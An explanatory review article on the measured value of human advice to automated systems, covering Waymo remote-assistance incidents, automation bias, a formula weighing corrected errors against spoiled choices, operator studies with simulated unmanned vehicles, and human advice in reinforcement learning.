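# When human advice helps automated systems, and when it hurts: the empirical findings

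## What advice to a machine is and how its value is measured

Many automated systems that plan routes, forecast sales, drive taxis or carry out office tasks work with a person who can inform, correct or overrule them. Researchers in robotics, psychology and computer science have measured what that person contributes, and their results range from large gains to losses. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one example from Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A driverless Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus had active signals. The worker replied "No", and the taxi drove past while pupils were still boarding.

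In this case, the car is the agent, an automated system that chooses or acts, and the remote worker is the advisor. Route planners, forecasting programs, and tool-using language models (AI systems trained to produce text) are also agents. Advice is human input that the agent may use in choosing but need not follow. Human input that replaces the agent's choice is an override.

Researchers have used the word "advice" loosely. In 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a system that could learn by being told, and later researchers applied the term to things as different as rules of thumb for a card game and demonstrations of a whole task. *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, a survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020), limits it to signals that a teacher can give without carrying out the task. The survey also describes an older list of the steps a machine needs to use advice: receive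 it, convert it into an internal representation, convert that into a usable form, add it to existing knowledge, and judge its value. The last step is easy to leave out, but without it a machine accepts bad advice as readily as good advice.

People who advise a machine have often seen its output first, which exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers errors of commission (the person follows a wrong recommendation) and omission (the person misses a problem because the machine failed to detect it). Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output.

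### What a person can tell a machine

A person can supply a fact that the machine lacks, propose an action, or forbid one. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language-model agents that work with people, uses roughly the same categories and calls them clarification, feedback and control, though its feedback also includes comments on half-finished work and its control includes taking over entirely. In one of its examples of a missing fact, a customer wants the cheapest economy flight a day later. The agent working alone never asks about the cabin, keeps the business-class booking and fails the task. When a person is available as an equal partner, the agent asks, gets the answer and books the right flight.

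Unlike a fact, a proposed action reflects the person's own reasoning, including any mistakes in it. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a remote worker gave a Waymo car directions to the kerb after it struck a child in Santa Monica. The worker had already decided where the car should go. A veto can stop a wrong action, but the machine then has to find the right one itself.

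A machine can request advice, or a person can step in unasked. The machine must first have detected its own uncertainty to make a request, while a person who steps in must have been watching closely enough to see the trouble in time.

### The machine on its own

To tell whether advice helped, one has to know the machine-alone baseline, which is how well the agent does on the same tasks with no human input. Wu and colleagues include this baseline in their test as a setting in which the agent completes the task alone. Many experiments on machine-assisted decisions also compare people who have the machine's help with people who don't, but a good result in that comparison doesn't show that the person improved on the machine. A poor judge who copies a good machine most of the time will easily do better than he would unaided, even though the two together do worse than the machine alone.

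In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged short accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines, some of them false. Each account came with a verdict attributed to a lie-detecting program. The researchers had made up the verdicts, setting them to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the chance that a true account gets a higher truthfulness rating than a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The more accurate verdicts alone scored 0.90, while people who saw them before giving their own scored 0.76.

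Lay people without tools detect lies at about chance level, according to the meta-analyses that Loconte and colleagues cite. The pair's 0.76 is much better than that but much worse than the program alone. With the weak program, the pair scored 0.57 and the program alone scored 0.54, a difference that was not statistically significant. The verdicts were simulated and the AUC comparison was exploratory, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But Kleinberg and Verschuere's earlier *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021) found the same pattern in an experiment with a working program. The program alone was 69% accurate, and letting people overrule it reduced accuracy to chance level.

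When the person is better than the machine, beating the machine alone is an easy test. A harder test is to beat whichever of the two does better alone, which researchers call synergy or complementarity. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, illustrate the difference with language models in both roles, letting stronger models correct a weaker one on competition mathematics. The weaker model's accuracy rose at some settings, but the combination was still less accurate than the stronger helper alone, so it made more sense to use only the helper. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds an upper benchmark, which is the result of optimally combining the information in the person's and the machine's separate predictions. A team can beat both of its members and still leave much of that information unused.

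### Counting the changes

When a task has a right answer, a helpful change is one in which advice turns the agent's wrong choice into a right one, and a harmful change is the reverse. The reply in Austin led to a harmful change, since the car had already stopped. Ma and Zhang call helpful changes rescues and harmful ones regressions. The change in accuracy is the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of cases. Swapping one wrong answer for another doesn't affect accuracy.

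Rates are more useful than counts for seeing what happens when the machine changes. Suppose the agent errs with probability b, and advice corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its right choices. Accuracy then changes by

b·c − (1 − b)·s

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived an equivalent formula for language models that reconsider their own answers. Accuracy afterwards is the initial accuracy times the share of right answers the model keeps, plus the initial error rate times the share of wrong answers it corrects. Subtracting the initial accuracy gives the expression above.

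Advice neither helps nor hurts on balance when c/s = (1 − b)/b. The right-hand side is the number of correct choices the machine makes for each wrong one, and it rises steeply as machines get better.

An advisor with c = 0.40 and s = 0.05 corrects two in five of a machine's errors and spoils one in twenty of its right choices. If the machine errs 30% of the time, 1,000 choices include 300 errors, of which the advisor corrects 120, and 700 right choices, of which the advisor spoils 35. Accuracy rises by 8.5 points. If the machine errs only 5% of the time, the same advisor corrects 20 of its 50 errors and spoils an average of 47.5 of its 950 right choices, so accuracy falls by 2.75 points. This advisor lowers accuracy whenever the machine's error rate is below one in nine.

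Measured values follow the same pattern. The table compares the worked example with three measured results. Two are for two of the models that Yang and colleagues had recheck their answers to GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. The third is from *Reasoning Jury* (2026), in which a model retried 877 flagged solutions after feedback from a panel of models. No people gave advice in those last three rows, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on who supplies the correction.

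| Case | b | c | s | c/s | c/s needed to break even | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, weaker machine | 30% | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | 2.3 | +8.5 |
| Worked example, better machine | 5% | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | 19.0 | −2.75 |
| Llama3-8B rechecking itself | 29.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 5.4 | 2.4 | +7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo rechecking itself | 6.4% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 7.5 | 14.6 | −1.5 |
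| Model retrying after a panel's feedback | 42.4% | 48.7% | 3.6% | 13.5 | 1.4 | +18.6 |

Of the two models in the middle rows, GPT-4 Turbo had the better ratio, but it still lost accuracy because it started with so few errors to repair. The panel's feedback looks excellent, but some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself, since the experiment had no condition in which the model retried without feedback. With the same c and s, a model that erred only 5% of the time would still lose about a point.

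The formula also covers automation bias. A person who accepts everything the machine produces has c = 0 and s = 0, so the pair scores the same as the machine alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance when the machine advises the person, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect output and under-reliance as rejecting correct output. When the person can overrule the machine, over-reliance keeps c low and under-reliance raises s. The same person can over-rely on the machine in some cases and under-rely on it in others.

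### From an error to a correction

The share c is the product of three probabilities: that the person notices the error, that they know a better choice once they have noticed it, and that the machine acts on their advice once they know one. Someone who notices 80% of the errors, knows a better choice for 80% of those, and gets the machine to act on 62.5% of what remains has the c of 0.40 used in the worked example. Each step succeeds more often than it fails, but 60% of the errors still go uncorrected.

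Noticing a machine's mistakes is hard partly because its answer is in view. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers routed 122 items to people because a model was unsure about them. The model got 76 of them wrong. Help drawn from the model's output raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the items the model got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. Overall, people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

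In the lie-detection experiment, participants freely objected to the program's verdicts, but they lacked relevant knowledge. The more confident the program was, the further they departed from its verdict, especially when it classified an account as a lie. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to participants overrating their own skill and partly to a general reluctance to accuse people of lying.

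Whether advice is followed depends on the machine or the rules around it, whereas an override takes effect automatically. A machine that follows advice more often does not necessarily do better, because following advice affects both halves of the formula. If the machine follows good and bad advice at the same rate, doubling that rate doubles both c and s, which enlarges whatever gain or loss the advice already produced. To turn a loss into a gain, or the reverse, the machine must follow good and bad advice at different rates.

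Ma and Zhang tested something close to this. Their models replaced an answer only if at least a set number of eight fresh attempts agreed on a different one. When the attempts were short programs that the computer ran, raising the required number from five to six cut harmful changes from 0.67 per 100 cases to none, while helpful changes fell only from 2.81 to 2.59. With a more accurate model as helper, raising the required number from seven to eight lowered the share of replacements that fixed an error from 84% to 54%, though the figure for eight is based on five distinct questions. A stricter filter allows fewer changes, but the ones it removes are not necessarily the harmful ones.

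When the machine asks for help, it takes over part of the job of spotting likely errors, and an advisor who would otherwise do harm can become helpful. Suppose the machine that errs 5% of the time makes most of its errors in one tenth of its choices, where it errs 30% of the time, and asks only about those. The advisor from the worked example now raises accuracy by 8.5 points on that tenth, or 0.85 points overall, whereas advising on every choice lowered it by 2.75 points. This gain depends on the machine being able to identify the choices it is likely to get wrong.

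So we can analyze each case of human advice by asking which steps worked and which failed. Failures at different steps need very different remedies. For example, a better display doesn't help a person who doesn't know the answer, and an expert's advice doesn't help if the machine doesn't use it.

### Where the formula stops

The formula treats all errors as equal, but a taxi that waits needlessly behind a parked bus loses a minute, while one that passes a bus as children are boarding may kill somebody. For the better machine in the worked example, the advisor is still worth having if the average corrected error matters about 2.4 times as much as the average spoiled choice. Some tasks, such as sales forecasting, have no clean right or wrong. A forecast can miss by ten units or by ten thousand, so the advisor's value has to be measured by comparing the size of the misses with and without the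 advice.

The formula also treats c and s as fixed, but they vary. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for judging decision software in hospitals, likewise says over-reliance is worst under time pressure and when the software has been highly accurate in the past, and warns that clinical expertise does not reliably prevent it in routine tasks.

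The advisor in the worked example kept correcting two errors in five as the machine improved from 30% errors to 5%. A real advisor would probably correct a smaller share, because the errors that remain in a good machine may well be obscure, and the person has had less and less reason to look for them. If c fell to 0.20 with s unchanged, the loss of 2.75 points would grow to 3.75. But a person who has stopped checking also tends to stop objecting. In that case s falls too, and the pair's score moves closer to the machine's own, while the person still has to be paid.

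## Operators guiding a team of simulated unmanned vehicles

Cummings, How and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, measured what a person adds to an automated planner in charge of four simulated vehicles: a helicopter-type drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The mission was to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. People working with the planner found up to 50% more targets than were found using the planner's own schedules, but the researchers found no measurable improvement in tracking or destroying targets. The 50% figure comes from only nine of the 31 participants.

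### Who decided what

The system, OPS-USERS, splits the planning between the vehicles and a ground station. The vehicles share out tasks by auction. Each vehicle calculates how much a task would improve the score of its own plan and bids that amount. The highest bidder gets the task, and the bidding repeats until no two vehicles claim the same one. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the auction took less than a second. The vehicles also scheduled their own refuelling.

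The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan, but not which vehicle did them. If an area seemed neglected, the operator could create a search task there, with a priority and a time window. When the planner proposed a new schedule, a button turned green and an alert sounded. The operator could then open a screen that compared the current schedule, the proposed one and a working copy. If the operator dragged a task into the working copy, the planner tried to fit it in. The task popped back out if time, fuel or more important tasks ruled it out. The operator then accepted the proposal, accepted the working copy or kept the current schedule.

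A search request was advice, since the planner might be unable to include it in its plan. The operator also had to label each target as hostile, friendly or unknown and approve every missile launch, because the planner could not take over these duties.

### Why the planner needed help with searching

A vehicle with time to spare before its next task could use it to search. To guide the search, the system divided the map into cells and gave each one a probability p of hiding an undiscovered target. When a vehicle observed a fraction f of the cell, the probability fell to

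p·(1 − f)

so a vehicle that saw 80% of a cell with a probability of 0.5 reduced it to 0.1. The probabilities then spread into neighbouring cells over time, because targets move. Each searching vehicle compared the paths open to it and took the one most likely to reveal something new, ignoring cells that another vehicle was already due to see.

The vehicles replanned every second, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, so the researchers limited each search path to four waypoints. If a vehicle had eight directions to choose from at each waypoint, it would have to compare 4,096 paths of four waypoints, but nearly 17 million paths of eight. A promising region beyond the fourth waypoint had no effect on the choice of path, so a vehicle could keep searching nearby cells while distant ones went unsearched. An operator who noticed this could create a search task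 in the distant region. The vehicle could then go straight there, because calculating the shortest route to a known destination takes little computation.

The operator didn't necessarily have more information than the system. The map's grey shading showed the system's own probabilities, including those for distant regions, but the system couldn't search far enough ahead to use them. With eight directions per waypoint, a computer a thousand times faster would extend the search by only about three waypoints. A planner that used a second, coarser map to choose distant destinations might improve much more, which would leave the operator with less to contribute. Cummings and colleagues measured the gain from the operator's help relative to this particular planner.

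Operators could also reason about where a lost target had gone. The system spread the possible location of an undiscovered target over the open cells around it, but the simulated targets followed fixed routes that neither the planner nor the operator knew. An operator who had watched a target head steadily north might well have guessed its location better than the system. Operators may also have received information that the planner did not. Cummings and colleagues describe a chat window that carried permission to fire, changes of priority and requests for status reports. According to an account of a later experiment on the same simulator, operators could also use intelligence from the chat to create search tasks. If the messages in the original experiment included such intelligence, it accounted for part of the gain.

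### The sessions and the obedient operator

Participants trained for about 30 minutes and then ran three ten-minute sessions. The planner prompted them to look at a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, with a different interval in each session and the order varied between participants. The software could usually produce a better-scoring schedule every ten seconds, but the researchers held each one back until the next prompt.

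For comparison, one operator simulated perfect obedience in 27 sessions, nine at each prompt rate. This operator opened the comparison screen at every prompt, accepted every schedule the planner proposed and never added a search task. The nine participants in the analysis, whom the researchers called collaborators, changed about 30% of the proposed schedules.

| Measure | Collaborators compared with the obedient operator | p-value |
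|---|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more, but no significant gain with prompts every 120 seconds | Below 0.001 overall; 0.411 at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every prompt rate | Below 0.001 |
| Time targets were tracked | No measurable gain; the planner managed 79–99% | Not reported |
| Hostile targets neutralised | No significant difference | 0.974 |

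The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the operators made no real difference.

The difference in area searched depended heavily on the prompt rate. The obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground as prompts became less frequent, while the collaborators' coverage levelled off once prompts were 45 seconds apart. At 120 seconds both sets of vehicles covered roughly the same area, with no significant difference. Cummings and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between schedules delayed tracking and attack tasks, leaving the vehicles more time to search. If so, some of the collaborators' 30% advantage came from running the planner at a rate that suited it badly. Intervals longer than 120 seconds, which the experiment didn't test, might have helped the planner further.

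The result for targets found is more convincing. At 120 seconds the collaborators covered about as much ground as the obedient operator but still found over 20% more of the targets, so they must have searched better places or searched them at better times. Cummings and colleagues credit them with recognising which areas had been missed and when to return to an area.

Tracking offered much less room for improvement. The planner already tracked its targets most of the time, so, like the better machine in the earlier worked example, it made few errors for people to correct. Tracking also depended on rapid calculations about the movements of several targets and vehicles at once, and operators could affect it only indirectly, by sending vehicles to look for lost targets. The experiment didn't test what operators would have done with direct control over tracking.

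Neutralising a target followed a simple rule, in which the armed drone shadowed any target the operator had marked as hostile until it received permission to fire. Cummings and colleagues still list neutralising targets as a task for people and machines together, because they want a person to decide whether to fire. That reason applies even if human involvement doesn't improve performance.

The simulation also left out some problems that might have given people more to do. No enemy could destroy a vehicle, and the planner did not model uncertainty about the vehicles' condition. In *Mixed-Initiative Strategies for Real-time Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Macbeth and Cummings used outdoor flight tests of a shared scheduling system to study vehicle failures and environmental uncertainty.

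### Nine people out of 31

All 31 participants were told to evaluate the planner's proposals when prompted, but a statistical clustering of their behaviour put only nine in the group that did so. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them some of the time. Cummings and colleagues left these 22 out of the comparison with the obedient operator because, they said, the nine had performed significantly better.

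Comparing only the best performers with the planner makes people look better than they are on average. The comparison shows that some people can improve on this planner, but an organisation that used a trained operator might not get one of them. Suppose that each of the nine found 50% more targets than the planner and that the other 22 matched it. The average gain over all 31 would be 14.5%. If the 22 instead found more than about 20% fewer targets than the planner, the average operator would have made things worse. The researchers did not report how the 22 compared with the obedient operator, so the average operator could have either helped or hurt.

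The nine also played more video games than average, and none had military experience. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles, which is a problem because the researchers designed the system for military expeditions.

It is also unclear whether following the prompts caused the better results, because nobody assigned participants to follow or ignore them. Participants who were quick with the interface may have found it easy both to answer every prompt and to spot neglected areas. If so, making slower participants answer every prompt would not produce the same performance.

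### What the obedient operator can stand for

The simulator couldn't run without a human because someone had to approve schedules, label targets and authorise missiles. Using an operator who accepted everything was a sensible way to approximate the machine-alone baseline. Using the same person throughout also kept reaction times steady, generally under half a second. The repeated sessions show how much the planner's results varied from run to run.

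But one person completed all 27 sessions. If that person was unusually quick or accurate at labelling targets, the baseline for neutralising them would be too high, and the planner would look better than it should. The obedient operator also doesn't represent an ordinary person with automation bias, who might accept every schedule too but would take longer and make mistakes on the other duties.

A planner designed to work without approval might also perform differently. The obedient operator had to wait for the next prompt even when a better-scoring schedule was already available. Using those schedules sooner might not have helped, since coverage fell as schedules arrived more often, but the experiment doesn't settle the question.

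The comparison also mixes two kinds of advice. Collaborators could add search tasks and change proposed schedules, while the obedient operator did neither. Sessions in which an operator added search tasks but accepted every schedule would have separated the two effects. I suspect the search tasks accounted for most of the difference, but the published comparison can't confirm that.

### How often to interrupt the operator

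*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) examined how the three prompt rates affected operators' workload and system performance. Rapid replanning could overload operators and worsen results. Poor performance was associated with a lack of consensus between operators and the automation about when to consider a new plan. Operators who ignored the automation's prompts and frequently forced their own replans increased their workload and made the vehicles perform worse.

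The nine collaborators seem to have mostly avoided this. They were busy for an average of 44% of each session, well below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance can drop sharply. Their workload did not differ significantly between prompt rates, though with only nine people a moderate difference would have been easy to miss.

Some operators resisted the planner because they disagreed with its priorities. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that about 35% of participants in the fixed-rate experiment found the planner frustrating. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Such a person might ignore a prompt because the last few proposals had seemed useless, rather than because they had too little time to read it.

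*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) reports an experiment in which operators could control how often they were prompted. Twenty-nine people each ran three 15-minute sessions, starting with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. A dial let them choose any interval from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. They used it in 54 of the 87 sessions. The starting interval still strongly influenced the average interval in each session, which had a median of 30 seconds in sessions that started at 30, 45 in those that started at 45, and about 93 in those that started at 120.

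Operators found the fewest targets and spent the least time tracking them in sessions that started at 30 seconds. They destroyed more hostile targets in sessions that started at 45 seconds than in any others. Unlike in the fixed-rate experiment, workload did not differ significantly between starting rates, and Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial helped people regulate their workload. The dial did not improve overall performance.

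Overload is therefore a poor explanation for the bad results at 30 seconds in this experiment. The starting rate also didn't significantly affect how often operators opened the comparison screen, and the average prompt interval didn't correlate with any measure of performance. Perhaps the alerts broke operators' concentration even when operators didn't respond to them, much as badly timed input can disrupt a language-model agent. The scenarios are another possible cause. Clare and colleagues describe them as different but similar in difficulty, and don't report whether each starting rate was always paired with the same scenario. If it was, the effect of a slightly harder scenario could be mistaken for the effect of more frequent prompts.

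There may be no single best rate of replanning. Maere and Clare (2010), in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. The best rate depends on how much destroying a target matters compared with losing track of one, and the operator and the planner may weight these differently.

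### Letting operators change the planner's goals

Clare tested a more direct remedy for the clash of priorities. In an experiment with 30 people, some versions of the interface let operators change mid-mission what the planner maximised, choosing either a single quantity or any combination of equally weighted quantities. Operators rated their performance and confidence highest when they could combine quantities, but neither system performance nor workload differed significantly from the version with fixed goals.

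Limiting operators to one goal at a time improved results on individual goals, such as finding new targets. It also led to some breaches of the rules of engagement, including destroying a target without permission. Advice about goals can affect every later schedule, so leaving something out of it does more damage than misplacing one search area.

Clare also describes an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people used an algorithm to plan drone missions in advance. Plans scored best on the two official measures, mission time and target value, when people used a version that did not let them adjust the algorithm's priorities. Participants later explained that they had also considered other factors, including how much risk they would tolerate, but neither measure gave credit for avoiding risk.

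## Human teachers advising reinforcement-learning agents

A drone operator's search task affected a single short mission, but advice to a learning agent can affect every later choice the agent makes. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. This is slow when rewards are rare, and a person who understands the task can spare the agent many failed attempts. The rewards also give some protection against bad advice, since an agent that follows a poor suggestion can learn that it didn't help. The amount of protection depends on how the agent incorporates the advice into its learning.

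### Rules, rewards, suggestions and judgements

A person can give the agent a general rule. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) cites the if-then rules of Maclin and Shavlik (1996) as an example. Because a rule applies in every situation that meets its condition, a single rule can guide thousands of choices, or spoil them if it is careless.

A teacher can also give the agent extra reward, such as +1 for a good move and −1 for a bad one. The learning algorithm needs no changes, because it treats this reward like any other. But the agent then maximises the sum of the task's rewards and the teacher's, and the policy with the highest sum may not be the best at the task.

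A teacher's suggested action influences the agent when it chooses what to do. In the simplest version, the agent takes the suggested action and learns from the result as usual.

A teacher gives a judgement after the action, calling it good or bad. Early systems converted judgements into reward, but later work found it more efficient to use them as evidence about which action is right, according to *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019). Judging is often easier than suggesting, because a teacher who couldn't have named the right move may still recognise a mistake. However, *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) points out that a judgement conveys less information, since a yes or no carries one bit while a suggestion that picks one of eight actions carries three.

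### Policy shaping

Griffith and colleagues introduced a method called policy shaping in 2013 that turns judgements into probabilities. (Bignold and colleagues use the same term more loosely, for advice that acts on the agent's choices instead of its rewards.) Suppose that an action is equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone comments on it, and that each of the teacher's judgements is correct with probability C, independently of the others. A positive judgement then multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and a negative one divides them by the same amount. If positive judgements exceed negative ones by d, the probability that the action is right is

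C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

Only the difference matters, so three positive judgements and no negative ones count the same as ten positive and seven negative.

With d = 3 and C = 0.8, the probability is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.98. With C = 0.55, it is only about 0.65, and the teacher would need a lead of 21 positive judgements to raise it to 0.98. When the action is right, the more reliable teacher needs five judgements on average to build up a lead of three, while the less reliable teacher needs about 210 to build up a lead of 21.

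The agent combines the teacher's advice with evidence from its own rewards by multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose that from experience alone it would choose action A 40% of the time and action B 60%, and that the teacher has given A three more favourable judgements than unfavourable ones and said nothing about B. With C = 0.8, the agent now chooses A about 57% of the time. With C = 0.55, it chooses A 46% of the time and still chooses B more often.

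The agent therefore needs a good estimate of C. If the true value is 0.55 and the agent uses 0.8, it gives an action with three more positive judgements than negative ones a 98% chance of being right, when the real figure is 65%. The overestimate does more lasting damage when an action has three more negative judgements than positive ones. The agent then gives the action a less than 2% chance of being right, when the real figure is 35%, so it will rarely try the action and rarely collect the rewards that could reveal the mistake. Underestimating C is less harmful because the agent only wastes some good advice.

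The assumption that a teacher's errors are independent can also fail. A teacher who has misunderstood the task will mark the same correct action as wrong every time, and each repetition makes the agent more confident that the action is wrong.

### Telling an agent what to do

Krening and Feigh compared policy shaping with their own method, which uses suggested actions and is named after Newton's laws of motion. Advice such as "right" acts as a push, and the agent keeps moving right for a set number of steps until "friction" returns it to its own choices. The agent also remembers each situation in which it followed the advice and repeats the action whenever that situation recurs. The teacher can correct a mistake because new advice replaces old, but rewards cannot override the advice in those situations.

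Twenty-four people aged 18 to 62 trained both a Newtonian agent and a policy-shaping agent, half starting with one and half with the other. Each agent had to find its way through a small Minecraft maze, rescue an injured person and reach the exit while avoiding radiation. Participants gave their advice by speaking. They could say only "up", "down", "left" and "right" to the Newtonian agent, but could praise or criticise the policy-shaping agent in their own words.

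The Newtonian agent earned more reward (p < 0.001), took less time to train (p < 0.001) and finished the task in fewer steps (p = 0.004). The number of spoken inputs did not differ significantly (p = 0.26). Participants found the Newtonian agent less frustrating and rated it higher on intelligence, clarity and speed of response.

These results compare two complete systems, so they don't show which part caused the difference. The policy-shaping agent used software trained on film reviews to classify each remark as praise or criticism. If the software misclassified some remarks, it lowered the C of the feedback that reached the agent, however good the teacher's judgement was. The experiment with people had no machine-alone baseline, so it doesn't show how much either agent gained from its teacher.

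Krening and Feigh included an unadvised learner in their tests with simulated teachers, programs that supplied advice from a prepared list. The Newtonian agent earned more reward in fewer episodes when it received advice more often. It learned faster with advice on 20% of its steps than a policy-shaping agent did with judgements on 98%. When each push lasted five steps, the advice "down" and then "right" was enough for the agent to complete the rescue in ten steps on every attempt, with a reward of 102.

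That shortest path ran beside the radiation. Four pieces of advice led the agent along a safer 12-step path, which earned a reward of 100, slightly less than the shortest path. Like the people who considered risk when they planned drone missions, a teacher might reasonably prefer the safer path despite its lower reward.

In one simulation, an agent that received advice on 20% of steps, with pushes that lasted five steps, learned quickly at first but ended up with a worse policy than an agent whose pushes lasted one step. It had stored advice that sent it into walls, and the program, which gave advice at random moments, took many episodes to correct it. This result would be misleading if applied to human teachers, because a person who saw an agent repeatedly hitting a wall would probably say something.

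### Suggestions and judgements from people

Simulated teachers can also be unrealistically good, since they don't get bored or press a key too late. Bignold and colleagues studied how people teach. Twenty university students with no machine-learning experience each helped an agent with Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Ten students gave evaluative advice, marking the agent's last action as right or wrong, which added or subtracted a point of reward. The others gave informative advice, telling the agent to accelerate left or right next. Everyone had about half a second per step to press a key or do nothing.

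The students who gave suggestions advised the agent on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037), and their advice was almost twice as accurate. The difference in accuracy was very large relative to the variation between students. They also gave advice at nearly twice the rate per opportunity, but the evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues counted it as significant because they set their threshold at 0.1146, well above the usual 0.05. That threshold exactly equals the p-value of another of their comparisons, which suggests that they chose it after seeing the results.

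The researchers had told all 20 students the best strategy beforehand, so ignorance can't explain the gap in accuracy. Bignold and colleagues suspect that timing caused it. The best action in Mountain Car is usually to keep accelerating in the direction of travel, so a suggestion to go left that arrives one step late is probably still correct. But a late "wrong" applies to a different action from the one the student meant, and an untrained agent's actions change almost at random. Consistent with this explanation, suggestions were least accurate around the middle of the valley, where the best action switches. In a task where the best action changes at every step, late suggestions would presumably be wrong too.

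On average, 66% of the evaluative judgements were positive. Bignold and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards praise, which earlier studies had also found, but most judgements would also be positive if the agent usually acted correctly. A real bias would matter for policy shaping, because the formula uses a single value, C, for the teacher's accuracy on both right and wrong actions. A teacher who praises nearly everything is much more accurate about right actions than wrong ones, so the agent would become too confident in its mistakes.

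The researchers slowed the agents' learning to give people time to teach, and they did not focus on how well the agents performed. Their experiment shows that people gave better advice in one form than in the other, but not how much the advice helped the agents.

### Advice about a few squares

Dagenais and David compared advised agents with an unadvised one. Each agent had to cross a frozen lake, a grid of 144 squares, about a fifth of which were holes. It earned one point for reaching the far corner and nothing for falling into a hole or stepping on safe ice. An agent rewarded only at the goal learns very little until it first gets there by chance.

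Before training began, the advisor rated some of the squares from −2 (a hole) to +2 (the goal). A human advisor could rate only 10% of the squares (about 14) or 5% (about seven), depending on the quota. Each rating came with an uncertainty u between 0 and 1, and the higher u was, the less the rating shifted the agent's starting policy. For example, an agent that knows nothing picks each of four directions with probability 0.25, and a rating of −2 with u = 0.5 lowers the probability of stepping onto that square to about 0.16.

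The table shows the average total reward over 10,000 attempts, which is the number of successful crossings. Without advice the agent managed 607.

| Uncertainty u | Person, 10% of squares | Person, 5% of squares | Program, all squares | Program, holes and goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 8,908 | 7,576 | 9,386 | 9,444 |
| 0.2 | 8,608 | 4,657 | 8,511 | 7,835 |
| 0.4 | 4,727 | 1,718 | 7,477 | 4,218 |
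| 0.6 | 2,738 | 1,360 | 2,752 | 2,089 |
| 0.8 | 1,908 | 629 | 1,454 | 878 |

Ratings for about seven squares raised the agent's success rate from 6% to 76% when the agent gave them full weight, but made almost no difference at u = 0.8. A person who rated 14 squares did about as well as a program that rated all 144, because the person could choose the squares that mattered.

In another version, two people each knew only part of the lake, and their ratings became less certain with distance from their own corner. When each person rated 5% of the squares, the agent made 5,544 crossings with the people at the start and the goal, but only 2,868 with them at the other two corners. The agent had to pass through the squares around the start and the goal, so reliable advice helped more there.

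Dagenais and David conclude that even uncertain opinions help, but their single human advisor had full information about the lake. The researchers varied how much weight the agent gave to that advice, so the lower rows of the table show good advice that the agent mostly ignored. The experiment didn't test an advisor who is confident and wrong. The human advisors also appear to have been the researchers themselves, who list their own growing experience with the ratings as a threat to validity. Repeating each condition 30 times averaged out luck in the agent's learning, but it couldn't show how much advisors differ.

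### The ladder rule

Correct advice can also do harm if the agent handles it badly. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) used a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. With the enemies removed, the agent learned a nearly perfect policy without help. The researchers then gave it the seemingly harmless rule to go up whenever it was on a ladder.

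To make the agent follow the rule, they raised its estimate of the future reward from going up while on a ladder. Reinforcement learners pass such estimates back to earlier moves, so a move becomes attractive if it leads somewhere valuable. Being on a ladder now looked valuable in itself, and so did any move that led back onto one. The agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again, and got stuck in a loop. If climbing down had subtracted as much as climbing up added, the agent would have gained nothing from the loop.

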